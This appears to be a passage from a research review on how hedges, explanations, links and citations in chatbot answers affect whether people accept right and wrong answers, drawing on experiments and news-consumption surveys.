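First-person hedges, unlike impersonal ones, also lowered people's average willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company therefore has a commercial reason to avoid the kind of hedge that improved accuracy most.

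The exact wording of a confidence signal can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after each of several dozen phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
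| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, though the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be. Acceptance never fell as low as 4% in the medical experiment, partly because people often reach the same answer to a yes-or-no question on their own.

### Explanations and links

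Users can follow a link to find out what is wrong with an answer, whereas a hedge only warns them to be careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults hard factual questions with two possible answers and showed them responses from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. They randomly added an explanation, three links, both or neither to the responses.

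| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

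However, if a chatbot is right nine times in ten, providing both an explanation and links would probably be best. People would get the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 69% for links alone, because the explanation leads them to accept more of the chatbot's right answers. Links alone would be better only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

All the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so the pages often contradicted the chatbot's wrong answers. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected the chatbot's answer when it conflicted with its sources. Visiting more pages didn't help in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where many web pages repeated the chatbot's mistake, so a link is useful only if the page it leads to is right.

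Even with good links, people usually accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. They did so 63% of the time when they opened at least one link and 76% when they opened none. People chose whether to open links, so some of that gap may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't. When the chatbot was wrong, links also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

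Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight contradictions, but this would have missed the other nine wrong explanations. None of the right answers had a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject because of a minor slip.

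### Citations that don't support the claim

Links are often much worse outside experiments, as the broadcasters' study of news answers showed. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people notice. Users of a public website put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

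Answers with more citations tended to win comparisons. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it, then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalized scale, one extra unit of either raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

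Users favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with useful ones. This is only a correlation, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. And a vote for an answer doesn't prove that the voter believed it. But training a chatbot on these votes would reward it about as much for adding an irrelevant link as for finding a good one.

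### What people say about clicking, and what they do

Press Gazette reports from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2026 that 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to the original source. The Reuters Institute itself gives 4%, which is the share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets. The two figures are consistent because only 9% of those surveyed used chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%.

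Others have confused the two groups. NUNS's *2026 Digital News Report*, a summary on the website of a Serbian journalists' association, applies the 42% to people whose main news source is a chatbot. Only 1% of respondents are in that group, so 42% of them would be 0.4% of all respondents. The opening summary of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% next to a figure for chatbot users, which makes it look as though hardly any users click, but the article gives the correct group further down.

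The same survey found that 19% of all respondents always or often click through from search engines and 17% from social media. Far more people get news from search and social media than from chatbots, so these figures don't show that chatbot users are less willing to click. Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% say they do so to verify facts.

These figures are all self-reported. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) instead uses browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

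The 1% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because it counts visits instead of people and covers every subject. It may also be slightly low, since Pew recorded at most three links per summary and reran the searches in April to collect them. Summaries may not have caused the whole drop from 15% to 8%, because they appear more often for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway.

The medical experiment offers a fairer comparison because Kim and colleagues both asked people about the links and recorded their clicks. Participants said they had relied on reading the linked sources themselves for 64–72% of questions, depending on the group, but they opened a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. If chatbot news users overstate their clicking by as much, the true figure is closer to 20% than to the reported 42%.

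People also check more when someone is watching. The 16 people who thought aloud in front of a researcher opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% for the 308 people in the online experiment. Of those 308, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues saw a similar split between people who always check and people who never do. Yet when Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, only 39 said they never verified answers.

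### Why people accept answers they say they don't trust

Across all markets, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, according to the Reuters Institute, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. The 20% figure mostly reflects people who don't use chatbots for news. Of those people, 17% trust chatbot news, compared with 44% of people who use it.

Trust looks higher in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a separate survey of nine countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who had used it for news. The gap between 72% and 44% is probably due to differences in the countries surveyed and the questions asked.

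Simon, who co-wrote the nine-country report, notes that many people have no clear view on whether to trust chatbots, so those who don't trust them don't necessarily distrust them. Most people (64%) said they used AI because it was faster and easier, while only 21% said they used it because it was more reliable than other sources.

Someone who values speed can reasonably accept an answer without much trust in it. If they think it has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would waste four minutes, the expected loss is 48 seconds. In the experiment with links, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question, so checking wouldn't be worth the time. Checking a drug dose clearly would be, because a mistake could do far more harm than wasting four minutes.

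Surveys also measure opinions of chatbots in general, so a person who reports doubting chatbots may still find nothing wrong with a particular answer. In the screenshot experiment, people who saw wrong answers rated them 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy on average, well above the midpoint.

### How much an accurate signal can achieve

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. This table applies the measured effects of a first-person hedge to three ways of using the chatbot.

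| Where the hedges go | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| On 15 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| On 15 answers at random | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| On all 100 answers | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Only the first policy helps more than it hurts, if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The last policy is like a permanent warning that chatbots make mistakes. The warning is the same on every answer, so it can't show users which answers to doubt. Its real effect may be smaller in both columns, because people tend to stop noticing a message they always see. In the screenshot experiment, the medical answers with the right dose and the wrong dose both ended with advice to consult a professional, so that advice couldn't help users tell them apart.

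Even accurate hedges prevent less than one of the 10 mistakes. They are still worth using where a chatbot can identify its doubtful answers, but this is difficult because tuning can make a model's confidence less reliable. High-confidence labels need more caution because they make wrong answers more believable. People also disagree about what confidence percentages mean.

The evidence is strongest for links to accurate pages, because they improved people's judgment of both right and wrong answers. Their main weakness is that few people open them. Several people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to show the relevant passage next to the claim so they wouldn't have to click. The team didn't test this, but even when the chatbot is wrong, readers can compare a passage with the answer, which they can't do with a confidence score.
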